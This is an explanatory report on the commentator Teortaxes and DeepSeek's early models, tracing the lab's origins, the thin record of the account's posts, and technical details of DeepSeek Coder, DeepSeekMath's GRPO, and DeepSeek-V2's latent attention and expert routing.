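# Teortaxes and DeepSeek, from the first releases in 2023 to DeepSeek-V2

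## The account, the lab and the surviving record

Teortaxes (@teortaxesTex) is a pseudonymous account on X (formerly Twitter) that comments on artificial intelligence, particularly on DeepSeek, a Chinese company that builds large language models. Many people outside the field first heard of DeepSeek in January 2025, when its cheap models set off a fall in American technology shares. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) reported that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% in a day. The profile of Teortaxes calls the account DeepSeek's first fan and dates its support to 2023. If that is right, the account was following the lab more than a year before the shares fell, through its releases from DeepSeek Coder in November 2023 to DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024.

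The account's display name includes a whale, after DeepSeek's logo, and Teortaxes calls the lab "the Whale" in posts. TMTPost's October 2026 article *当DeepSeek成为一种亚文化* ("When DeepSeek becomes a subculture") reports that young Chinese users call DeepSeek "big fat fish", also because of the logo. No dated count of the account's followers has turned up for 2023, 2024 or the present, so the size of its audience is unknown.

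The account's temper is better documented than its politics. Teortaxes is a fan of DeepSeek who will list the lab's faults but tends to defend it first. In late December 2024, DeepSeek V3 came 22nd on AidanBench, a private test that rewards a model for giving many different, coherent answers. Teortaxes blamed the test for combining several qualities into one number, but then conceded much of the point, writing that "All DeepSeeks are very repetitive" and that the lab still trailed the "Western frontier" in post-training, the tuning that follows a model's main training run. Teortaxes also said that low scores for both coherence and novelty would prove the account wrong. The exchange survives in the newsletter *deekseek v3 the six million dollar model*, which sides with the test but agrees with Teortaxes about the repetition.

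On open weights and the rivalry between the United States and China, the surviving quotations contain jokes and that one comparison with the West, which is unfavorable to DeepSeek, but no argued position. One joke is that an earlier model would sometimes stop repeating itself if threatened with "toppling CCP or whatever".

### A hedge fund's laboratory

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese quantitative fund, which trades on the output of computer models. Liang Wenfeng, who had studied AI at Zhejiang University, cofounded the fund in 2015. The best source for what Liang wanted is *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), an interview that the Chinese outlet Waves published on 23 May 2023, before DeepSeek had released anything. This report uses Cosmia Nebula's English translation.

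By Yu's account, High-Flyer had more than 100 billion yuan under management in 2021. It set up an AI company in 2019 and built a computing cluster, Firefly I, with 1,100 graphics processors for about 200 million yuan. Two years later it spent 1 billion yuan on Firefly II, which had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. People in the industry commonly considered 10,000 A100s the minimum for training a large model from scratch. Yu cites the outlet Caijing Eleven, which counted no more than five companies in China with more than 10,000 graphics processors. Besides High-Flyer, these included the big internet firms.

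Liang told Yu that "just a few cards would be enough" for purely quantitative investing, and attributed the purchase to curiosity about what AI could do. A business partner gave a similar account to the Financial Times, which Ma quotes. The partner remembered Liang, with "a terrible hairstyle", talking about a 10,000-chip cluster to train his own models, and said nobody took it seriously. It helped that Liang began buying in 2021, before Washington limited exports of AI chips to China.

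High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would start a laboratory for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human intelligence across the board. Yu gives the date as 11 April, where other accounts have 14 April. The announcement borrowed a motto from the film director François Truffaut, "Be insanely ambitious, and insanely sincere", which the translator could not trace. The fund chose the name DeepSeek in May, and the company came into legal existence on 17 July 2023 with High-Flyer as its investor. (A Beijing company under the DeepSeek name may be two months older.)

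Liang's reasons, as given in May, were mostly scientific. He suspected that human thought might essentially be a process of language, so that human-like AGI could come out of language models, and he wanted to test this. DeepSeek would do research and leave applications to others. "If we have to find a commercial reason, we probably can't", he told Yu. Venture capitalists wanted to cash out quickly, so DeepSeek relied on High-Flyer's research budget and chips. He also promised that DeepSeek would share most of its training results publicly, so that even a small app could use large models cheaply. He said this half a year before DeepSeek had a model to share, and the following year's releases can be compared with the promise.

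The lab remained self-financed for some time. In a second interview with Yu, in July 2024, Liang said that he had no plans to raise funds and that the real problem was the ban on advanced chips. The number of chips the lab could use by then is disputed. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, introduced its translation of the interview with a guess by the analyst Dylan Patel that the lab had access to more than 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper processors. The company admitted to 10,000 of the older A100s, which is the only sourced figure for 2023. The self-financing has since ended, and TMTPost reports a new funding round of 100 billion yuan.

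### The releases, November 2023 to May 2024

- 2 November 2023: DeepSeek Coder, models for writing program code, with 1.3 to 33 billion parameters.
- 29 November 2023: DeepSeek LLM, general-purpose models with 7 and 67 billion parameters; the paper followed in January 2024.
- January 2024: DeepSeekMoE, the lab's first mixture-of-experts design.
- February 2024: DeepSeekMath, a model for mathematics.
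- March 2024: DeepSeek-VL, which takes images as well as text.
- May 2024: DeepSeek-V2, a much larger general model with a new form of attention.

The first date comes from Epoch AI's *DeepSeek Coder 33B*, an entry in the research group's model database. For the releases of January to March 2024, this report uses the months of the papers, which *DeepSeek Core Readings*, a set of personal reading notes, lists in order. A paper and its model can come out months apart. *Timeline of DeepSeek* lists DeepSeek Coder as a product launch on 1 February 2024, about when its paper came out but three months after the model became publicly available to download. The difference matters for judging a self-described first fan, because praise for DeepSeek Coder would have been early in November 2023 but not in February 2024.

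### Terms

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. It reads and writes in tokens, which are often pieces of words. "Unhelpful" might be split into "un", "help" and "ful".

A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters and run them, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. The files can be enormous. DeepSeek-Math-V2, a mathematics model that Willison described on his weblog in November 2025, takes up 689 gigabytes. Most people therefore use even open models over the internet and pay the API price, which sellers usually quote per million tokens. At its launch, DeepSeek V3 cost $0.14 per million tokens read and $0.28 per million written, compared with $3 and $15 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, according to *deekseek v3 the six million dollar model*. A job that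 reads two million tokens and writes one million would have cost 56 cents with DeepSeek V3 and $21 with Sonnet.

Much of the discussion of DeepSeek is about attention and mixture of experts, which *A Review of DeepSeek Models’ Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists first.

Attention is the step in which a model, working on one token, draws information from earlier ones. In "Maria dropped the plate and it broke", a good model processing "it" should draw mostly on "plate". The model computes three lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the values in proportion to those weights. If "plate" gets a weight of 0.8, four fifths of the information that "it" receives at this step comes from "plate".

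The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the model stores them in the KV cache. To add a token to a text of 1,000, it computes keys and values for the new token only and looks up the rest. A conversation of 10,000 tokens needs ten times as much memory for its cache as one of 1,000, and every user of a busy service needs a separate cache.

Between the attention steps each token passes through a second kind of block, a feed-forward network. An ordinary model has one such network per layer and every token goes through all of it. A mixture of experts (MoE) has many smaller networks, the experts, and sends each token through only a few. *DeepSeek V2 MLA technical review* (2026) gives the rule in its simplest form:

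output = Σ gᵢ · FFNᵢ(x), with gᵢ = sᵢ if expert i is among the top K, and gᵢ = 0 otherwise.

Here x is the token's current list of numbers, FFNᵢ is the i-th expert, and sᵢ is that expert's score from a small routing network. Suppose there are eight experts, K is 2, and the highest scores are 0.5 for the third expert and 0.3 for the seventh. The output is 0.5 times what the third expert returns plus 0.3 times what the seventh returns, and the other six don't run.

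The parameters that run for a given token are called active parameters. DeepSeek-V2 has 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active (Clark 2024, *Import AI 372*), so each token uses about 9% of the model. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may need different experts and all 236 billion parameters must be available.

The last two terms, contamination and distillation, affect how to interpret a good score. Contamination is the presence of test questions in a model's training data. If a model read a programming puzzle and its solution on a web page during training, a correct answer may show little more than memorization. Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, for instance on 100,000 worked solutions that the stronger model wrote. Distillation is hard for outsiders to prove. DeepSeek V3 sometimes told users that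 it was ChatGPT, and some people took this as a sign of distillation from OpenAI's models. But *deekseek v3 the six million dollar model* points out that text in which an AI claims to be GPT-4 is all over the internet. A model could learn to make such claims from that text.

### What survives of the posts

Teortaxes's posts from 2023 may well still be on X, but none about DeepSeek has turned up in a form that others can cite and check, whether as a quotation, an archived thread or a dated link. The available evidence of what Teortaxes said about DeepSeek that year is second-hand and dates from later.

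The oldest trace is in AI News, a newsletter that summarises each day's discussion of AI on X and elsewhere. An issue from mid-May 2024, dated by its news of GPT-4o and of OpenAI's partnership with Reddit, reports that Teortaxes called the Reddit deal a bigger breakthrough than Q*, a rumoured OpenAI research project. The remark was presumably a joke and has nothing to do with DeepSeek, but it shows that an English-language newsletter was picking up the account's posts within weeks of the V2 release. The newsletter's index entry for its issue on the V2 launch tags eight people, but not Teortaxes. This is weak evidence that Teortaxes was silent about the launch, since the newsletter tags only the people it chooses to feature.

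Teortaxes's earliest datable remarks on DeepSeek are about V3 and were made in late December 2024, nearly fourteen months after the release of DeepSeek Coder and more than seven after that of V2. In them, Teortaxes wrote of having "hoped that the team will do something by V3" about the repetition, described how V2.5 behaved under threats, and knew what some users had been doing with the coding version of V2. Teortaxes had evidently been using the models for a while and almost certainly knew the lab's work during 2024, but none of the remarks mentions a model from 2023.

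Other traces are less useful. In January 2025 AI News (2025) cited the account on the efficiency of V3, in a digest that the newsletter credits to a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such a digest is good evidence that a post existed, but not of its exact wording. The *‘DeepSeek’ directory* on gwern.net, the site of the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, lists two items under the name teortaxesTex, without dates or text. The surviving record is also biased, because newsletter editors keep remarks that strike them as sharp or funny. A dull or mistaken post about DeepSeek from early 2024 was therefore less likely to survive than a good one.

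The only remaining evidence for the 2023 date is the account's own profile. The owner of an X account can rewrite the profile at any time, and visitors see only the current version. The line that says 2023 was written at some later date, possibly after DeepSeek had become famous and early support had become something to be proud of. It may be true, but it can't show what Teortaxes said about DeepSeek Coder in the week it came out, or whether Teortaxes said anything. A saved link to a post from that week could, because the number in the address of an X post encodes the time of posting, but none has been found.

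## DeepSeek Coder, DeepSeek LLM and DeepSeekMath

Since none of Teortaxes's posts from the time of these releases has turned up, the fullest early case for DeepSeek comes from another pseudonymous writer, DaseindustriesLtd, who posted *The state of open-source LLMs as of summer 2024* on the forum The Motte in July 2024. DaseindustriesLtd presents DeepSeek as the only known group that was both trying to reach the frontier and teaching others how to get there. The essay gives four reasons, which readers can check, for considering the lab technically serious: its papers are candid, they report failures, the lab carries out the plans it announces, and its models still perform well on tests it did not choose.

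### DeepSeek Coder

DeepSeek Coder came in sizes of 1.3, 6.7 and 33 billion parameters, and its license allowed commercial use. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *DeepSeek-Coder* that they trained the models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. About 87% of the data was source code in 87 programming languages, from public GitHub repositories created before February 2023.

The main novelty was the order of the files in the training data. Most programs consist of many files that use one another's functions, but earlier code models were generally trained on each file separately. DeepSeek searched every repository for lines such as Python's "import" to work out which files depended on others, then joined them into one training example with the dependencies first. If main.py imports tools.py, tools.py comes before main.py. Because files sometimes depend on each other in a circle, the algorithm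 picks the file with the fewest unmet dependencies at each step, even if it still has some.

Training on whole repositories had a small benefit. Guo and colleagues tested the 6.7B model on completing code that requires information from other files, with relevant snippets supplied. The training raised the share of exact matches from 14.5% to 16.2% in C#, but only from 16.0% to 16.1% in Python. The paper's introduction somewhat overstates this gain when it says that the method can "significantly boost" this ability.

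DeepSeek also split half of the files into a beginning, a middle and an end, and trained the model to produce the middle from the other two parts. Code editors use this ability to suggest code when the programmer's cursor is in the middle of a file. In trials with the smallest model, splitting every file gave the best results at filling gaps but the worst at ordinary completion, so DeepSeek chose to split only half of them.

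The main results are for HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems that the researchers extended to seven other languages, and MBPP, a set of 500 simple Python problems. CodeLlama is Meta's code model. "Base" models have only been through the main training run, while the others were also tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | HumanEval, Python | HumanEval, eight languages | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
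| CodeLlama 34B, base | 48.2% | 41.0% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, base | 49.4% | 44.7% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B, base | 56.1% | 50.3% | 66.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.2% | 64.9% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B, tuned | 79.3% | 69.2% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 | 84.1% | 76.5% | 80.0% |

DeepSeek Coder's lead over CodeLlama is clear, since even the 6.7B model beat a CodeLlama model five times its size. Its lead over GPT-3.5 is smaller, at about five problems on HumanEval in Python, and GPT-3.5 was slightly ahead on MBPP. On 180 newer problems from contests on the programming site LeetCode, the 33B model solved 27.8%, against 23.3% for GPT-3.5 and 40.6% for GPT-4 Turbo. That is eight more problems than GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5 solved seven of the 44 hardest and DeepSeek Coder solved four.

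Test questions in the training data may have inflated these scores. DaseindustriesLtd, an admirer, says flatly that the data was contaminated, and that most observers therefore dismissed the model as another Chinese fraud. Guo and colleagues were less certain. They deleted any code that shared a run of ten words or symbols with HumanEval, MBPP or two mathematics tests. But they also noticed that DeepSeek Coder and GPT-4 Turbo did better on the LeetCode contests of July and August 2023 than on later ones, and wrote that they could not rule out contamination.

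The GitHub data end in February 2023, so a leak of those summer problems would have had to come from elsewhere, such as the instruction data, whose origin the paper barely describes. The summer problems may also just have been easier. Scores for contests held after the model's release on 2 November would help show whether there was a leak, because those problems cannot have been in its training data, but the published table groups problems by difficulty, not by month.

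The ten-word filter also misses reworded test questions. A web page that asks for "the items two lists have in common" shares no ten-word run with a test question about "shared elements of the given lists", but gives away the same solution. *Soft contamination*, a study of the open model Olmo 3's training data, found such near-duplicates for every MBPP problem. Training on duplicates raised scores by up to 22 percentage points. The study doesn't cover DeepSeek, but even a quarter of that effect would exceed the margin over GPT-3.5. The margin over CodeLlama is safer, partly because CodeLlama was presumably trained on many of the same web pages.

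Later use mostly supports the ranking. DaseindustriesLtd reports that DeepSeek Coder outperformed CodeLlama and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B in practice, that researchers kept finding it the strongest open model to compare against, and that it matched GPT-3.5 on a new private test from the AI company Cohere. But the model was narrow, and at its release it ranked 23rd of 30 tracked models on Epoch AI's general capability index, which includes common-sense and school mathematics questions.

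DeepSeek Coder's instruction tuning was thin. *DeepSeek Core Readings 0*, the Coder installment of a series by the pseudonymous writer 152334h, points out that the paper gives the subject one short section and says little about the data. DeepSeek was still struggling with this half a year later. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024), the paper on the successor model, says that poor instruction following hurt the model on complex programming tasks.

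### DeepSeek LLM

*DeepSeek Core Readings 1*, 152334h's notes on the DeepSeek LLM paper, describes the general-purpose 7B and 67B models as close in design to Meta's LLaMA. DeepSeek trained them on 2 trillion tokens of Chinese and English.

Much of the paper concerns scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to small training runs in order to plan large ones. With a fixed amount of computing, a lab can train a big model on little text or a small model on a lot. DeepSeek wrote the budget as C = M · D, where C is the total number of arithmetic operations, M is the number of operations per token (a measure of the model's size) and D is the number of training tokens. The best choices came out as

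M = 0.1715 · C^0.5243 and D = 5.8316 · C^0.4757.

The two exponents are nearly equal, so extra compute should go about equally to a bigger model and to more text. With ten times the compute, the best model uses about 3.3 times as much compute per token and is trained on 3.0 times as many tokens.

The dimensions of DeepSeek's 67B model imply about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per token, or 10²⁴ for the whole run. For that budget, the optimum under the formulas is a model about a third larger, trained on 1.5 trillion tokens rather than the 2 trillion DeepSeek used. The lab thus stayed fairly close to its formulas but chose a somewhat smaller model, which takes less compute to run. 152334h disputes details of how the paper counts operations, but accepts that the predictions held at the 67B scale. The experiments also showed that better data favors larger models, so a law fitted to one lab's data may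 not hold for another's.

The obvious comparison for DeepSeek's 67B model was LLaMA-2 70B. 152334h writes that DeepSeek's models performed about as well as Meta's on English tests, despite being trained on much less English, and that the 67B model compared better with its Meta counterpart than the 7B did. DaseindustriesLtd likewise rates the 67B model as roughly equal to LLaMA-2 70B, adds that it "also could code", and calls it less impressive than DeepSeek Coder.

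To reduce the risk of rewarding memorization, DeepSeek also tested its models on new LeetCode contest problems, a Hungarian mathematics exam and IFEval, which measures whether a model follows explicit instructions. The 67B chat model beat every other model in the comparison except GPT-4. But 152334h found that the paper refers to a figure of the LeetCode results that it doesn't include. 152334h also joked that every lab seems obliged to call its model second only to GPT-4.

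The paper's subtitle was "Scaling Open-Source Language Models with Longtermism". Longtermism usually means the ethical view that improving the far future is a moral priority, and DaseindustriesLtd couldn't tell whether the word was a joke at the expense of effective altruists, many of whom hold that view. In the paper, DeepSeek used it to mean a long research program with open models. DeepSeek promised reports on code models and mixture of experts, a larger and better dataset for the next version, and more work on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own answers.

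### DeepSeekMath

DeepSeekMath is a 7-billion-parameter model built from Coder v1.5, which DeepSeek had made by training its general 7B model on another 2 trillion tokens, mostly code. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Coder v1.5 on 500 billion more tokens, 56% of them from a new collection of mathematical web pages.

They collected these pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, as follows:

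1. They trained a small, fast classifier to tell 500,000 known mathematical pages from 500,000 random ones.
2. They ran it over 40 billion web pages and kept the highest-scoring.
3. They looked for websites from which the classifier had already taken more than 10% of the pages. On those sites, people marked the addresses that held mathematics, such as the questions section of the forum MathOverflow.
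4. They added the pages that the classifier had missed there to its training examples, and started again.

After four rounds, they had 35.5 million pages containing 120 billion tokens. They stopped because about 98% of the fourth round's data had already appeared in the third. To check the quality of the data, they trained copies of a 1.3B model on different collections. The copy trained on DeepSeek's pages scored 23.8% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, compared with 14.3% for the best public alternative and 2.9% without mathematical training.

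The paper is now better known for its reinforcement learning method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how good an answer is likely to be. Training then rewards answers for beating the prediction. GRPO saves the memory and computing for that network by having the model answer the same question many times and comparing the answers with one another. The score of answer i is

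Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where rᵢ is its reward. Suppose a model answers a question five times, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If only one answer is right, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4. The right answer scores (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = +2, and each wrong answer scores (0 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −0.5. On an easier question with four right answers, each of those scores only +0.5 and the single wrong one −2. Rare successes and rare mistakes thus have the most influence.

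Training makes the tokens of answers with positive scores more likely and those of answers with negative scores less likely. For each token it maximizes

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL.

Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. The clipping stops a single update from going too far. With ε at 0.2, if a token in a good answer had a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 earns no further credit. KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

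DeepSeek used about 144,000 questions with 64 answers each, and a trained reward model supplied the rewards. If all the answers to a question earn the same reward, comparing them provides no training signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. The paper credits GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek's later R1 model.

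On MATH, a set of competition problems, GRPO raised the model's score from 46.8% to 51.7%. GPT-4 scored 52.9% and Google's Gemini Ultra 53.2%, so this was a remarkable result for a model with 7 billion parameters, but these scores are for solutions without tools. When the models could write and run code, GPT-4 scored 69.7% and DeepSeekMath, before reinforcement learning, scored 57.4%.

Shao and colleagues also sampled many answers to each question to see what the reinforcement learning had changed. The most common answer was now right more often, but the chance of getting at least one right answer had not risen. The method seemed to make the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, without adding "fundamental capabilities".

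### Testing the claim of seriousness

The papers are mostly candid, with lapses. Guo and colleagues volunteered the evidence of contamination in their own test. But they also wrote that the smallest DeepSeek model beat the larger StarCoder and CodeLlama at filling in single lines of code, although the table beside that claim shows CodeLlama 13B ahead of that model on average. In Python, CodeLlama 13B even beat DeepSeek's 33B model, by 68.3% to 65.4%. *DeepSeek Core Readings 0* noted the Python result and commented that "Usually Deepseek is more dignified than this."

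The reported failures are more convincing, because some of them put the lab at a disadvantage. According to *DeepSeek Core Readings 1*, adding 20 million Chinese multiple-choice questions to the tuning data sharply raised DeepSeek LLM's multiple-choice scores. The lab left the questions out of the final models because it judged that they improved test-taking and not intelligence. It also reported that more mathematics in the tuning data made the models repeat themselves, the fault that Teortaxes conceded in December 2024. For DeepSeekMath, the researchers found that training on scientific papers from arXiv, a common practice, brought no clear benefit and sometimes did harm, though such papers still made up 10% of the final model's training data. They also reported that the model could not handle problems about triangles and ellipses in a trial run.

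DeepSeek also carried out most of its announced plans. It published the promised reports on code and mixture of experts in January 2024, which was easy because they were nearly finished when it announced them. In the Coder paper, it made a harder promise to build stronger code models on top of larger general models. It did this in June 2024 with DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which it built by training DeepSeek-V2 on 6 trillion more tokens.

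152334h objects that the original evidence for this plan was poor. Coder v1.5, the first attempt, was slightly worse at programming than its predecessor and better at mathematics and language, and 152334h calls the paper's favorable conclusion "motivated reasoning". DeepSeekMath gives the plan some support, at least for mathematics. In a small experiment, a model trained on code before mathematics scored 21.9% on GSM8K, against 19.1% for one trained on general text first. DeepSeek continued its mathematical work, and the much larger DeepSeek-Math-V2 reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, as Willison noted. DeepSeek was less open with DeepSeek-Prover, a model for formal proofs. 152334h skipped its 2024 paper because it came with no code, weights or data.

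The best evidence from outside the lab's own benchmarks is the first progress prize of the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems. A team from Numina, a group working on AI for mathematics, won it in mid-2024 with a version of DeepSeekMath-7B that it had trained further. The system solved 29 of 50 problems, and it is unlikely to have memorized the answers because the problems were private. DaseindustriesLtd adds that the next three teams also used DeepSeekMath, and quotes Numina as saying that larger models, including CodeLlama 33B and Mixtral 8x7B, had trouble beating it because of its extra training on mathematics.

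The prize shows that DeepSeekMath was an unusually good starting point, but not that the model could have solved 29 problems as released. Three other teams started from the same model and finished lower, so Numina's own work clearly mattered. The problems were also easier than those of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the result has no bearing on Coder or the 67B model. Even DaseindustriesLtd says that DeepSeekMath in normal use performed far below the level its paper reported.

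### Copying and distillation

The DeepSeek papers borrow plenty from earlier work, and they credit it. DeepSeek Coder, for example, used filtering rules from the StarCoder project. DaseindustriesLtd grants that the paper offered little that was new, but praises it as a nearly faultless combination of known methods. Some people suspected that DeepSeek was also copying in secret, and DaseindustriesLtd repeats a Western researcher's joke that the lab's progress measured "the number of foreign spies embedded in the top labs". The papers can't rule this out, since secret copying would leave few traces in them. But it is less needed to explain the lab's progress, because the papers record its own scaling experiments and dead ends, and each model visibly builds on the last.

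Distillation is harder to judge, because the papers give too little detail about who or what wrote the example answers used for tuning. The most serious allegation came much later, in a February 2026 Anthropic post on "distillation attacks". The *‘DeepSeek’ directory* summarizes the post as concerning more than 16 million conversations from over 24,000 fake accounts, and names three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Those totals are for all three labs combined, so they don't show DeepSeek's share. The allegation concerns models made long after DeepSeekMath, and is not evidence about how the lab trained its first three releases. No citable copy of a reply from Teortaxes, or of any ranking of labs by seriousness, has turned up.

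## DeepSeek-V2: attention, experts and price

DeepSeek released V2, a general-purpose model, on 6 May 2024. No post by Teortaxes about its attention, experts or price has turned up from that May or June. According to DeepSeek's model card, V2 cost 42.5% less to train than the lab's earlier 67B model, its KV cache was 93.3% smaller, and its maximum speed of generating text was 5.76 times as high. All three figures are correct, but each depends on its baseline.

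### Multi-head latent attention

Attention runs in many parallel copies, or heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. V2 has 128 heads in each of its 60 layers, and every key and value is a list of 128 numbers. With ordinary attention, the cache would hold 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per layer for each token, which may be only part of a word. Zhou (2026), in *DeepSeek-V2*, a review of the paper, puts the total across all layers at 1,966,080 numbers per token, or 3.9 megabytes at two bytes each.

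Engineers could already shrink the cache with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key and one value. kexue.fm's *The Tug-of-War Between Cache and Performance*, a Chinese blog post from the week after the release, explains that models of about 70 billion parameters usually have eight groups. Such a model needs a server with eight graphics processors (GPUs), and each GPU can then handle one group. But sharing keys and values gives the heads less varied information to work with, which can hurt quality.

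MLA gives every head its own keys and values but stores neither. It works as follows:

1. A learned matrix D shrinks the token's current list of 5,120 numbers, h, to a list of 512, the latent vector: c = D · h. This is the down-projection.
2. For each head i, two more learned matrices expand the latent into a key and a value: kᵢ = Uᵢ · c and vᵢ = Vᵢ · c. These are the up-projections.
3. The cache keeps c and discards the keys and values.

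It might seem that the model must now rebuild every old key whenever it adds a token. It can avoid this by rearranging the multiplication. A head scores an earlier token by multiplying its query q with the token's key, and

q · (Uᵢ c) = (Uᵢᵀ q) · c.

The model can therefore transform the new query once and compare it directly with the stored latents. Suppose the latent is the number 3, and the up-projection multiplies it by 2 and by 1 to produce the key (6, 3). With the query (1, 4), the score is 1 × 6 + 4 × 3 = 18. Applying the same weights to the query instead gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 6, and multiplying that by the latent gives 6 × 3 = 18 again. A similar step removes the need to rebuild the values.

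This takes more arithmetic. McCormick (2025) estimates that it needs four times as many operations as standard attention, because each comparison uses 512 numbers instead of 128. Generation is still faster, because the usual bottleneck is reading the cache from memory and all the heads use the same latent.

The remaining problem is word order. Most models handle it with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that the score reflects the distance between two tokens. In MLA, the rotation would come between the query and the matrix Uᵢ. Because the rotation differs for every earlier token, no single transformation of the query would work for all of them, and the model would again have to rebuild the keys. The kexue.fm blogger had discussed this with DeepSeek's team and had no good answer. DeepSeek tried ALiBi, which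 uses no rotation, but it did clearly worse.

DeepSeek's solution was to add a second, small key of 64 numbers that carries only the position. The model computes it directly from h, rotates it and stores it, and all 128 heads share it. Each head also gets an extra 64-number query to match. The score becomes

(content query · content key + position query · position key) / √(128 + 64).

The shortcut still works for the first product, and the second accounts for word order. For each token, the cache holds 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per layer, or 34,560 over 60 layers. A grouped-query attention cache of the same size would have only 2.25 groups.

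DeepSeek also reported that MLA gave better results than ordinary attention, which is surprising for a method that discards information. *On MLA*, an independent set of small experiments, only partly supports this. In models with 35 million parameters and rotary positions, MLA had a perplexity of 96.7 (lower is better), against 94.3 for ordinary attention and 102.2 when all heads shared one key and value. MLA did better than ordinary attention when the models had no rotary positions, but did worse again at about 300 million parameters. V2 is about 700 times as large as the bigger of these models, so the experiments can't refute DeepSeek's result. They do support the more modest claim that MLA saves a lot of memory with little loss of quality.

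### The 93.3% reduction

Ordinary attention would store 1,966,080 numbers per token, so V2's 34,560 would be a 98.2% cut. DeepSeek's figure is lower because its baseline, the 67B model, already had a fairly small cache. Zhou overlooks this and describes the 67B model as using ordinary attention. ponder.ing's *DeepSeek LLM*, a summary of the earlier paper, lists grouped-query attention and 95 layers for that model. If it has the usual eight groups and 128 numbers per key or value, it stores 2 × 8 × 128 × 95 = 194,560 numbers per token, and V2 stores 82.2% fewer.

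The rest of the reduction comes from rounding. Lyons (2025), in *DeepSeek MoE & V2*, notes that DeepSeek also compressed the stored numbers to about 6 bits each on average. If the 67B model used the standard 16 bits, the comparison is:

- DeepSeek 67B: 194,560 × 16 = 3,112,960 bits per token
- DeepSeek-V2: 34,560 × 6 = 207,360 bits per token

That is a cut of 93.3%, which matches the published figure and suggests that the assumptions of eight groups and 16 bits are right. MLA and the change in layers made the cache 5.6 times smaller, and rounding made it another 2.7 times smaller. A server with 400 gigabytes free could hold about 15 million tokens of V2's cache, compared with 1 million for the 67B model.

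Rounding doesn't require MLA, so DeepSeek could have applied it to the older model too. It also helps when combined with MLA. In *QuantMLA* (2026), a low-bit cache for DeepSeek's R1 model could hold 2.36 million tokens on eight GPUs, compared with 0.66 million for the 16-bit version.

### Small experts and shared experts

V2's expert design came from *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a paper DeepSeek published in January. The paper describes two faults in mixtures with only 8 or 16 experts. Each expert has to cover unrelated subjects, and several experts learn the same common knowledge.

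To fix the first fault, they split each expert into smaller ones and used more of them at a time. A model that picks 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. If each expert is split into four and the model picks 8 of 64, it has 4,426,165,368 combinations, with the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation. To fix the second, they set aside a few shared experts that process every token, so that the other experts need not duplicate common knowledge. They credit an earlier paper with the prototype of this idea.

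Most of V2's layers have 160 routed experts and 2 shared ones, and each token passes through both shared experts and 6 of the routed ones:

output = u + Σ FFNⱼ(u) over the shared experts + Σ gᵢ · FFNᵢ(u) over the six chosen experts.

Here u is the token's list of numbers as it enters the layer, and gᵢ is again the expert's routing score. The router calculates the scores by multiplying u by a learned list for each routed expert and converting the results into numbers that add up to one.

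Left alone, a router may keep choosing the same few experts, so the rest never get enough training. Dai and colleagues therefore added a penalty during training:

penalty = α · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ,

where fᵢ is the expert's share of the tokens, scaled so that 1 is a fair share, and Pᵢ is its average score. Take two experts, with each token going to one of them. If both get half the tokens and average scores of 0.5, the sum is 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1. If the first gets every token with an average score of 0.9, the sum rises to 2 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 1.8.

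Too strong a penalty hurts the model, because it sends tokens to unsuitable experts. For speed, balancing work across GPUs matters more than balancing it across the experts on each GPU. According to Zhou, V2 therefore put a small weight on balance between experts (α = 0.003) and larger weights on communication (0.02) and on balance between devices (0.05). It also limited each token to experts on three devices. If a device was still overloaded during training, it skipped the tokens with the lowest scores.

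Before V2, the evidence for the design was good, though it came from DeepSeek's own tests. A DeepSeekMoE model with 2 billion parameters matched a model that used GShard, an earlier Google design, and had 1.5 times the expert parameters and computation. A 16-billion-parameter version performed about as well as LLaMA-2 7B with roughly 40% of the computation. In a preliminary run, a 145-billion-parameter version was comparable to DeepSeek 67B with 28.5% of the computation.

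### Training cost and speed

The 42.5% saving is per token of training. Lyons quotes the V2 paper's figures of 300,600 GPU hours per trillion tokens for the 67B model and 172,800 for V2. V2 uses less than a third as many active parameters, but GPU hours fell by a smaller proportion, partly because moving tokens between experts on different GPUs takes time.

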